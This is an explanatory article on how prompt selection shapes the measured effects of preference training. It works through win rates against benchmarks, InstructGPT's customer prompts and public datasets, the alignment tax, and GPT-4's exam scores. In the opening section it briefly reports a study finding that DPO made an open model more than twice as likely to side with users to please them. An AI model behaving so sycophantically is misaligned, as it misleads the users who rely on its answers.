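# Choosing test prompts for measuring the effects of preference training

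## What preference training changes and how its effect is measured

Preference training is a stage of language model training in which the model learns from judgments about which of two or more answers to a prompt is better. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. The two best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) was the first large example. By late 2023, nobody could release a good chat model without preference training, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers who train models for reasoning or agent work, where a program can check the outcome, now often skip it, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains.

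The measured effect of preference training depends on the evaluator's choice of prompts. After training, a model can win many more comparisons on requests from real users but do no better, or even worse, on an exam. In an early statement that Lambert reprints, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that DPO had improved its models' results in human preference evaluation but lowered their benchmark results. Explaining such results requires knowing how the training works and what each kind of test can detect.

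### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard recipe, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set it out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), begins with the SFT model. It writes two answers to each prompt, and people mark the one they prefer. In RLHF, developers then fit a reward model, a second network that gives every answer a score r, so that differences in score predict the human choices:

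P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Under the reward model, two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and because the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies without the penalty.

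DPO does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the language model itself implies a score for each answer. This score rises with the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the SFT model. Substituting the score into the formula above gives a loss that developers can minimize directly on the pairs. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model ranks the pair incorrectly.

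Neither method defines what "better" means. The model learns whatever separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones, which is often presentation. Lambert prints two answers to the question of what RLHF is, from the same 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model before and after DPO. The SFT version wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. The DPO version gave much the same information at greater length, in numbered lists with bold headings. Preference training can also change how a model treats users. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that after the DPO stage, Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was more than twice as likely to side with users in order to please them.

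Preference pairs can also teach skills. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, describes training the reasoning version of the model on pairs that no judge had compared. The preferred answer always came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a Qwen model about fifty times smaller. Before this training, the model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks. More supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The old complaint that preference training only changes style is therefore wrong as a general claim, though it is true of many individual models.

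### What a win rate registers and what a benchmark registers

A win rate is the share of test prompts on which a judge, either a person or a language model, prefers one model's answer to another's, with ties counted as half. To measure the effect of preference training, an evaluator can compare the trained model directly with its own SFT version, where a 50% win rate means no effect. The evaluator can also compare each of them with a third model and take the difference between the two win rates. Two common test sets are AlpacaEval 2, with 805 instructions from five datasets, and Arena-Hard, with 500 technical queries. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) uses versions of GPT-4o as the judge for both.

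Because the judge sees the whole answer, a win rate reflects correctness, instruction following, tone, length and layout. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, estimated some of these effects separately, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models. With length held constant, Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold type) was associated with a 19-point higher win rate, and refusing the request with a 31-point lower one. Length also affects win rates. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges compared summaries of news-length articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although the average difference in length was only 13 or 14 words.

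The choice of judge changes the result as well. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a small check on 30 pairs, each comparing a Markdown version with plain prose. Two human annotators chose Markdown 57% of the time, and four of the five model judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The exact figures are uncertain with so few pairs and annotators, but a gap of that size could make a modest improvement look large with no change in the models or the prompts.

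Voters' preference for formatted answers may not be entirely bias. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Heavier use of bold type went with 19% higher odds of winning when they accounted for other formatting, and 11% higher odds when they also accounted for length and language. They could not tell whether bold type swayed voters or whether better answers tend to have clearer structure. Separating these explanations would require an experiment that varies the layout and keeps the content fixed.

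A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored against known correct answers. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K consists of school math problems. Usually, a program extracts the final letter or number from the model's answer and compares it with the answer key. For coding tasks, the program runs the code against tests. Most benchmarks score only whether the final result is correct, so a warm tone or a well-organized explanation doesn't affect the score. IFEval is one exception, since it checks whether an answer follows explicit instructions about its form.

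Many papers on preference training report both kinds of measure. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) is typical: it gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, then scores on MMLU, GSM8K and four other benchmarks to check for an "alignment tax", a loss of general ability caused by the training. *Olmo 3* gives enough detail to follow one model through one DPO stage. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, each the mean of three runs:

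| Test | How the answers are scored | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | Win rate, adjusted for length | 43.9 | 50.6 | +6.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Code passes tests | 67.8 | 75.1 | +7.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | Correct final answer | 57.6 | 62.7 | +5.1 |
| MMLU | Correct option | 74.9 | 74.8 | −0.1 |
| MATH | Correct final answer | 94.4 | 92.4 | −2.0 |
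| IFEval | Obeys explicit instructions | 77.9 | 75.9 | −2.0 |

Lambert puts the standard deviation of most such evaluations at between 0.25 and 1.5 points, so the MMLU change is noise and the two-point losses are small. Two of the benchmarks gained about as much as the win rate did, so the larger differences don't fit a simple pattern of chat scores rising while benchmark scores fall. Someone who had tested only on MMLU would have concluded that this DPO stage had no effect.

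### The prompt mix as a set of weights

Any result that averages over prompts depends on how many prompts of each kind there are. If each kind is a stratum, then

measured effect = Σ (share of the stratum) × (effect in the stratum)

where the sum runs over all the strata and the shares add up to 1. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, made this a formal requirement. If a set of prompts is a mixture of two others, the score on the mixture must be the same mixture of the two scores. They added the condition that an answer more likely to win must score higher, and proved that a form of win rate is the only measure that meets their requirements. A win rate with no statement of the prompts behind it is therefore incomplete, in the same way as an average with no population.

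An invented example shows how much the shares can change the measured effect. Suppose a judge compares a trained model with its SFT version, and the effect is the trained model's win rate minus 50 points.

| Stratum (invented numbers) | Share of prompts | Effect | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 60% | +20 | +12 |
| Factual questions | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 20% | +5 | +1 |
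| All user prompts | 100% | | +13 |

On the user prompts, the trained model wins 63% of comparisons, an effect of +13 points. A benchmark made only of factual questions gives the second row all the weight and shows an effect of 0. Both numbers are correct, because the effect depends on the mix of prompts as well as the model. For a company whose users send 20% writing requests and 60% factual questions, the same model would show an effect of +5 points.

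That recalculation is valid only if the effect inside each stratum is the same in both places, which is doubtful when strata are broad. In the French arena data, Zilinskas and colleagues found that heavier use of bold type was associated with 64% higher odds of winning in conversations about politics and government, but only 15% higher odds in those about education. The estimates for the smaller topics are imprecise, so their exact order is unreliable. But a single stratum called "questions" would have hidden any such variation, so two services with the same share of "questions" could get different results.

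The shares often come from a chat log, a record of real conversations between users and a model, such as WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M or ShareGPT. Logs are useful because users wrote the prompts for their own purposes, and each kind of request appears as often as those users sent it. However, the proportions come from one service at one time, and researchers filter raw logs to remove greetings, near-duplicates and requests that the tested model cannot carry out. The *Olmo 3* team, which used WildChat as a source of training prompts, removed requests for images and some of the greetings, and thought the model behaved better as a result. Applying the same filter to a test set would change the shares in the formula, and therefore the measured effect. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, before their analysis, so their 19 points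 for Markdown were measured on the conversations that remained.

### Four reasons for a gap

When a win rate on user prompts rises and a benchmark score does not, the cause may be different prompts, different scoring, a different answer format or way of prompting, or a real loss of skill in the model. Published comparisons usually mix several of these causes. The seven cases from 2022 to 2026 are most useful if the reader checks which of the four causes each one isolates.

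Different prompts alone can produce a gap, as in the invented example, even if the same judge scores everything. An evaluator can check for this by scoring responses to both sets of prompts the same way and reporting the results for each stratum separately.

Different scoring methods can give different results on identical prompts. If two answers to a GSM8K problem both reach the right number but one has clearer steps, a judge will probably prefer the clearer one, while both get the same benchmark score. The two kinds of score are still correlated. Zilinskas and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 across 38 models between the French arena ranking and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad summary of benchmark results. For LiveBench, with 17 models, the correlation was 0.42. Statistically removing the influence of formatting from the votes did not make them a better measure of capability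 in this data. The adjusted ranking had a slightly lower correlation with all seven benchmarks they compared, though none of the differences was statistically clear.

A change in answer format can lower a model's benchmark score even when its knowledge is intact. Benchmark programs look for answers in a particular format, and Lambert warns that formatting alone can drop a model's score from 60% to nearly zero. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an example in models trained with DPO and two related methods. On multiple-choice questions of commonsense reasoning, the models tended to discuss the options without choosing one, or to reply that they did not know, and their scores fell. The paper treats this as forgetting, partly of the task format. Some of those replies might still have been useful to a person asking the same question in a chat.

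Real losses of skill are harder to establish than papers sometimes suggest. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as the average score before training minus the average after it, on benchmarks unrelated to the preference data. This definition counts every drop as forgetting, even one caused by a change in answer format. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that as the strength of alignment rose, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.2 to 65.5 on GSM8K and from 71.4 to 69.3 on MMLU. The paper calls the decline in reasoning slight, which fits the MMLU result but not the GSM8K one. Llama 3.1 8B lost only about two points on GSM8K under the same treatment. The scores alone don't show how much of Qwen's 17-point drop came from worse arithmetic and how much from answers that the scoring program failed to read.

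Better evidence comes from testing several skills in the same trained model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measured performance on three tasks after a variant of DPO. The model kept its ability to extract information, lost 3.5 points on a task with structured JSON output, and did catastrophically on a routing task, its worst in all eight training runs. Extraction also required JSON output, so a general inability to produce structured text cannot explain the pattern. With only three tasks, the paper leaves the cause open. To investigate it, an evaluator would have to read the failed answers and ask the same questions again in a format that suits the trained model. If the answers are still wrong, the model has lost the skill.

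## InstructGPT: customer prompts against public language datasets

The problem goes back to OpenAI's work on InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-3, which had only learned to continue text, and trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to follow instructions. About 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which used roughly 13,000 prompts. Labelers also ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

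Labelers strongly preferred the trained model to GPT-3 on requests from OpenAI's customers. The PPO model scored well below GPT-3 on several public datasets for reading comprehension and translation. The InstructGPT paper describes both tests in enough detail for readers to check how much of the difference comes from the prompts.

### Where the customer prompts came from

The prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models by hand. Most of these customers were using an early InstructGPT trained with SFT only, and they regularly saw a notice that OpenAI could train on what they typed. The team excluded requests from customers' finished products, so the sample mostly covers people experimenting.

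The team then removed prompts from the log that shared a long opening passage, kept at most 200 prompts per user, and assigned each user's prompts to only one of the training, validation and test sets. If a shop owner pasted 50 product descriptions into the same request for an advertisement, a random split would put some of those requests in the training set and others in the test set, and the test would partly measure how well the model had learned one template. Removing prompts with the same opening catches many such copies, but misses them when the product description comes first. Splitting by user keeps those copies in the same set. An appendix describes the cap and the split as applying to organizations, which would be stricter, since colleagues may share templates.

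These rules also affect how much each customer counts. The test set has 3,196 prompts from nearly 1,800 customers, an average of 1.8 each, and the cap prevents any single user from supplying more than about 6% of it. This is a sensible way to measure how well the model serves a range of customers. An evaluator would have to give heavy users more weight to measure how well it handles the average request on the service.

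Labelers sorted the prompts into ten use cases. The examples below paraphrase the paper's illustrative prompts, which the researchers invented to resemble real ones.

| Use case | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write an advertisement for a product |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
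| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Translate a sentence into Spanish |
| Summarization | 4.2% | Summarize a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | Look up "cowboy" on Google |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | Answer a question about a supplied story |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

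These shares describe the data for the reward model. The test set, which came from customers new to the model, has a somewhat different mix of requests. Closed-domain tasks, in which the answer must come from text in the prompt, make up 11.8% of the test set but 19.4% of the reward model's training prompts. Test prompts are also shorter, averaging 115 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 199.

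Labelers had to guess what each customer wanted, because they could not ask the customer or see what the answer was for. They skipped a prompt if the task was very unclear, but still marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts. Their guidelines counted a request for clarification as a helpful reply if the instruction was too confusing. The win rates depend on the labelers' reading of each prompt, which the paper acknowledges may differ from what the customer meant.

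### What the labelers preferred

In direct comparisons, labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size on 85 ± 3% of prompts (95% confidence interval). They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size.

Part of that advantage came from giving GPT-3 the customers' prompts alone. When the team added a "few-shot" prefix, a piece of text that encourages GPT-3 to follow instructions, before each prompt, InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71 ± 4%. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team used the one that earned the highest score from the reward model.

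Neither number isolates the effect of preference training, because InstructGPT had also gone through SFT and GPT-3 had not. Against the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, InstructGPT won 73.4 ± 2% of comparisons, an effect of about +23 points. This is still an approximation, because that SFT model had trained for 16 passes over the example answers, whereas reinforcement learning started from a separate version trained for two passes with some ordinary internet text mixed in.

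The labelers might have preferred InstructGPT because it had learned their own tastes. To check, the team hired new labelers who had produced no training data, and these labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The new labelers came from the same contracting companies and followed OpenAI's instructions, so the check tests the effect of individual taste better than it tests whether people with a different idea of a good answer would agree. The criteria for the final evaluation also differed somewhat from those used in training, because labelers put helpfulness first when ranking training answers but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, where InstructGPT was still preferred.

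The team also compared InstructGPT with models trained on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with instructions attached. They made each model by fine-tuning the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from one collection. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model on 78 ± 4% of customer prompts and to the T0 model on 79 ± 4%. InstructGPT differed from both models in training method as well as training prompts, since neither had any preference training.

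Comparing the FLAN and T0 models with OpenAI's SFT model is a better test of the prompts, because all three learned by imitating example answers. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, and the T0 model won 26.8%. Losing about 70% of comparisons is a large difference, although the paper describes both models as performing slightly worse. Training GPT-3 on a million examples of public tasks prepared it less well for these customers' requests than training it on about 13,000 prompts that were closer to those requests.

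### What happened on the public datasets

Results on the public datasets differed from those on customer prompts. SQuAD v2 and DROP contain questions about passages, and DROP questions often require comparing or combining numbers. Both use F1, which measures word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. In HellaSwag, the model chooses which of four endings best continues a short description. The French-to-English test uses BLEU, which measures the overlap in short word sequences between a translation and a reference translation.

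The scores below are for the largest models, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Zero-shot" prompts contained only an instruction and the question, and "few-shot" prompts also contained solved examples. PPO-ptx is a version of PPO that OpenAI designed to reduce the losses, and the name InstructGPT normally refers to this version.

| Dataset | Prompt | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
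| SQuAD v2 | Zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD v2 | Few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | Few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | Few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English | Zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | Few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

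Without examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored about 21 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD, 14 on DROP, 15 on translation and 4 on HellaSwag. SQuAD and DROP each have about 10,000 questions, so gaps of that size cannot be due to chance.

Preference training caused only part of these losses. On zero-shot DROP, SFT caused most of the loss, lowering the score from 27.5 to 15.8. SFT also lowered the HellaSwag score, and the PPO model scored within two points of the SFT model with or without examples. The clearest losses from reinforcement learning are on SQuAD, where the PPO model scored 14 points below the SFT model in both settings, and on translation, where the gap was 13 points without examples and 8 with them.

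InstructGPT improved on some public datasets. On TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% for GPT-3 and 27% for the SFT model to 75% for the PPO model. On RTE, which asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage, zero-shot accuracy rose from 56% for GPT-3 to 70%. The losses on public benchmarks were concentrated in reading comprehension and translation.

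### The alignment tax and PPO-ptx

Ouyang and colleagues called these losses an "alignment tax" and wanted to avoid them because they give people a reason to use a more capable but less aligned model. AI safety researchers also use the term more broadly. As markovial and Dakara explain, it can include extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance.

The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines the "performance tax" as the amount by which an aligned model scores below an unaligned baseline on some capability. For InstructGPT, the natural baseline is GPT-3, so the tax includes any loss from SFT as well as from preference training.

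OpenAI's remedy was to keep practicing the original task. During reinforcement learning, PPO-ptx also trains the model to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data, the internet text and other writing on which GPT-3 first learned. It maximizes

average of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(z)

In the first part, the model π writes an answer y to a customer's prompt x. The reward model scores the answer r, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the SFT model. In the second part, z is pretraining text, and the value rises as the model assigns that text a higher probability. Setting γ to zero gives ordinary PPO. OpenAI used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8, with eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning answer, which doubled the training time.

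The change recovered most of the losses, and labelers liked the answers about as much as before. The zero-shot SQuAD score rose from 43.7 to 59.9 and the translation score from 24.2 to 34.3. The HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's. The team tried different values of γ on SQuAD and DROP, so the recoveries on HellaSwag and translation are better evidence that the method works on tasks it was not tuned for.

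On the smallest model, the team also tried the simpler remedy of raising β to keep the model closer to its starting point. Even with β at 100 times its usual value, scores on SQuAD and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply, so this worked less well than training on pretraining text again.

The paper lists losses on DROP, SQuAD and translation that remained under PPO-ptx, but their size depends on the prompt. Without examples in the prompt, the largest model scored about 4 points below GPT-3 on SQuAD and 12 points below it on DROP. With examples, it matched GPT-3 on SQuAD and was 2 points below it on DROP. The SFT model had nearly the same zero-shot DROP score as PPO-ptx, so reinforcement learning can't explain much of the 12-point gap. Translation stayed 3 to 5 points below GPT-3. PPO-ptx also lowered the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 75% to 69%.

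### How much the prompt mix explains

Ouyang and colleagues attributed InstructGPT's better results than the FLAN and T0 models to the mix of prompts. Public datasets favor tasks that a program can easily score, such as classification and question answering, but those made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. They added that the inputs in public datasets may be less varied than those real users send.

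The same reasoning would explain a small benchmark gain alongside a large win rate, but not a fall in benchmark scores. If the effect were zero or positive on every kind of prompt, the average could not be negative, whatever the mix of prompts. Either the model became worse at some kinds of prompts, or the datasets' scoring penalized something in its answers that the labelers did not mind.

The customer results do not rule out that the model became worse at answering questions. Suppose InstructGPT had won only 40% of comparisons with the SFT model on classification and question answering, and 81% on everything else. Given each use case's share of the customer data, the overall win rate would still be 73%, almost exactly the published figure. This hypothetical example shows how an average could hide a substantial loss. Separate win rates for each use case would have revealed any such loss.

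Some evidence suggests that scoring played a part. On customers' closed-domain tasks, labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. Yet on SQuAD, which is also a closed-domain task, InstructGPT scored below GPT-3 in the zero-shot test. These results are compatible because an answer can be faithful to a passage and still get a low F1 score.

One of the DROP examples in the paper asks which age group was the second largest, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". Imagine that a model answers, "The second largest group was 25 to 44." All three words of the reference are there, but they are only three of the answer's eight words. F1 combines these two proportions:

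F1 = 2 × (3/8 × 1) / (3/8 + 1) ≈ 0.55

The correct answer gets 55 out of 100 under this simple word count, though a labeler might prefer it to the bare numbers. The scoring program also cut off each answer at the first line break, so an answer that began with an introductory line could lose everything after it.

The few-shot scores offer a rough check on this explanation, since examples in the prompt show the model what kind of answer the program expects. With examples, the SFT model no longer showed a loss on DROP, scoring 35.9 compared with 35.3 for GPT-3. This suggests that it could still do the task but needed to see the format. Examples helped the PPO model less. It remained 8 points below the SFT model on DROP and 14 points below it on SQuAD. It may have lost some skill, or it may have kept answering in its usual way despite the examples.

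The success of PPO-ptx does not show which explanation is right, because pretraining text could restore a skill or just the habit of continuing a pattern in the same style. The HellaSwag results weakly favor the second explanation. PPO made little difference to the SFT model's score on this test, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to four endings instead of having it write an answer. But HellaSwag also tests a different ability, so PPO could still have made the model worse at reading comprehension or translation. The best way to find out would be to have people grade the models' SQuAD and DROP answers for correctness alone.

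### Whether the test was fair to GPT-3

Customers had written the test prompts for a model that follows instructions, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. A user could ask InstructGPT for movie ideas, but GPT-3 worked better when the prompt gave a heading and the first few ideas in a list for it to continue.

The team therefore built a second test set from prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 models. The results did not change significantly. Labelers still preferred the InstructGPT models, although PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes. This is good evidence that the preference did not depend on how customers phrased their requests. The two test sets still had other things in common, including the labelers, their instructions and the company whose customers wrote the prompts.

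The source of the test prompts also limits how far the result applies. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT on prompts from the same service, and its reward model on answers to the same kinds of requests. Testing on new customers' prompts shows whether the model learned something more general than individual customers' templates. This is the right test for a company deciding whether to offer the model to more customers of the same kind. The FLAN and T0 models had not been trained on prompts from the service, so a neutral comparison of the training collections would need prompts from a source that none of them had used.

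OpenAI's customers in this period were also an unusual group. Most had joined through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, and about 96% of the prompts were in English. The researchers saw InstructGPT follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, but they did not measure how often. The win rates are therefore evidence about mostly English requests from early customers and provide little evidence about other groups.

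### What later studies found about the tax

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of loss in OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. They compared the model after RLHF with its SFT version, so the result excludes any damage from SFT. As training continued and the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Scores on commonsense questions rose at first and then fell, so an evaluator who tested only the finished model would have missed the early gain.

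Their most effective remedy was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF. They also tried mixing in pretraining text, an approach close to PPO-ptx, but averaging did better on two of three benchmarks. A refined version of averaging, which varies the proportions by layer, raised Zephyr-7B-β's reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 8.1% to 9.3%. So the two kinds of score can improve together, although Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully remove the tax.

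The size of the tax also depends on the training algorithm. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with a standard RLHF method, which raised its Arena-Hard score from 6.5 to 21.8 but lowered its IFEval score from 59.6 to 47.0. When they changed how the algorithm discourages large updates, the model scored 20.1 on Arena-Hard and 55.6 on IFEval. Across six general benchmarks, the change cut the loss from 12–16% to 4–5%. The amount of training data can matter as well. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B lost 5.4 points after DPO on all the harmlessness pairs, but only 1.1 points after DPO on a random 5% of them.

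Newer experiments can separate causes better than the InstructGPT study did. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained two OpenAI models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing power. For one model, they replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. That model did better on 44 of 53 tests of alignment and related behavior, and significantly worse on three. Because the rewards followed written criteria and the tests did not focus on general skills, the result provides little evidence about how much preference training harms reading or translation. But the same design would work for preference training and would make the cause of any difference in benchmark scores much clearer.

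Average scores can also hide losses. If a model forgets the answers to 100 questions and learns the answers to 100 others, its score stays the same. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore counted the two kinds of change separately and corrected for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. They found that models showed low to moderate forgetting after instruction tuning, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, and clear gains in mathematics. Merging models' weights did not reliably prevent the forgetting, so the success of averaging in Lin and colleagues' experiments may not carry over to other kinds of training. Harmon and colleagues also warn that a newly wrong answer may mean only that the prompt no longer draws out something the model still knows.

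This method works on InstructGPT without retraining, because Ouyang and colleagues released their models' written answers to the public datasets, including SQuAD and DROP. A researcher could match the answers question by question and read the ones that PPO turned from right to wrong.

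## GPT-4: user prompts and exams in the same report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave results for both exams and user prompts. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it. On 70.2% of prompts from OpenAI's users, labelers preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's. Because the two results compare different pairs of models, they don't together show that preference training pleased users without affecting exam scores.

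| Models compared | Exams | User prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 before and after RLHF | 73.7% and 74.0% correct | No result |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Bar exam: 213 and 298 points out of 400 | Labelers preferred GPT-4 on 70.2% |

GPT-3.5 had already gone through RLHF, and OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that it used the same process for GPT-4. The 70.2% reflects every difference between the two models, including their pretraining. The technical report does not measure RLHF's effect on user prompts.

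User prompts may have understated the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile of test takers and GPT-4 around the 90th. Yet the announcement says the difference between the models could be subtle in casual conversation and became clear only on tasks that were complex enough. If many user prompts are easy, a large gain in ability will have little effect on the win rate.

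### The exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4's base model, which was trained only to predict text, and to the finished model. The finished model had also received some supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison measures the effects of more than preference training. The finished model scored higher on 13 exams and lower on 15. The last column of the table below converts the percentages into numbers of questions.

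| Exam | Questions | Base model | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 60 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +7 |
| SAT Math | 58 | 91.4% | 86.2% | −3 |
| AP Art History | 80 | 72.5% | 66.2% | −5 |
| AMC 12 (competition mathematics) | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% | +3 |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% | −34 |

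Most of these exams are too short to show whether RLHF helped or hurt in a particular subject. The 12-point gain on the AMC 12 comes from three questions. The chemistry olympiad score rose 11.6 points, but treating the two models' scores as independent gives a margin of error of about 18 points either way for the difference. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question could be more precise, but the report gives only totals. The AP Chemistry score also rose, and the combined gain of 15 correct answers out of 120 on the two chemistry exams is the best hint of a real change in one subject. Still, among 28 exams, a few are likely to move together by chance.

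The average gives every exam the same weight, so one AMC 12 question counts as much as 43 questions on the medical test. Counting every question equally gives 78.0% before RLHF and 77.8% after it, a net loss of seven correct answers out of 3,338. Overall accuracy barely changed under either weighting, though the model may have forgotten some answers and learned others.

The art history result is also hard to interpret because the model apparently took the exam without the pictures. The scores after RLHF match those OpenAI reported for GPT-4 without image input, where a text label with a meaningless filename replaced each picture. With the pictures, the finished model scored 81%. OpenAI also noted that models without image input often failed AP Statistics questions by replying that they could not determine the answer because there was no graph. Such a reply earns nothing on an exam, while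 a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If RLHF made the model more likely to say that a picture was missing, its exam score could fall even though that reply would serve a user better than a guess.

OpenAI may also have had to work to keep the average stable. It wrote in its announcement that RLHF lowers exam performance "without active effort", which suggests that it took steps to avoid an alignment tax, as it had with InstructGPT. Neither document describes those steps. Other developers using RLHF cannot assume that exam scores will stay stable without such effort.

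### What the exam prompt already supplied

Like GPT-3, the GPT-4 base model only continues text, so it might follow a question with another question. According to the announcement, it needed prompt engineering "to even know that it should answer the questions".

The exam prompts showed the model what form its answer should take. The art history prompt, which OpenAI printed as an example, starts with the heading "Answer key" and gives five solved problems. Each has a question, four options, an explanation and a closing sentence that states the correct letter. The new question follows in the same layout and stops where its explanation should begin. The model writes the explanation, and the program then takes the letter the model chooses.

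By that point, the examples in the prompt have shown the model that it should answer, how much to explain and how to present its choice. Preference training teaches a model to do these things when a user simply asks. The examples let the base model do them too, so the exam mostly measures whether the model picks the right letter. The answer-key layout may even have put the RLHF model at a slight disadvantage, since it had learned to respond in conversations.

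Free-response questions would have been more revealing, because the model has to decide what a good answer looks like. OpenAI left them out of its comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF. It explained that the two models were hard to compare "on an even footing", since its way of collecting these answers, which for most questions was a simple request, probably favored a model that could follow instructions. This bias is a good reason not to treat the scores as a measure of knowledge. But users also need the model to follow simple requests, so the comparison omitted the part of the exams where RLHF was most likely to help.

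Research on open models supports this explanation. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on 21 datasets, with solved examples in the prompts. The base models averaged 59.4 and the tuned models 59.1. Tuning raised the score in half of the pairs and lowered it in the rest. The tuning usually combined SFT and RLHF, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

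İrsoy and colleagues also built models between each pair by mixing their weights:

W = W_base + λ (W_tuned − W_base)

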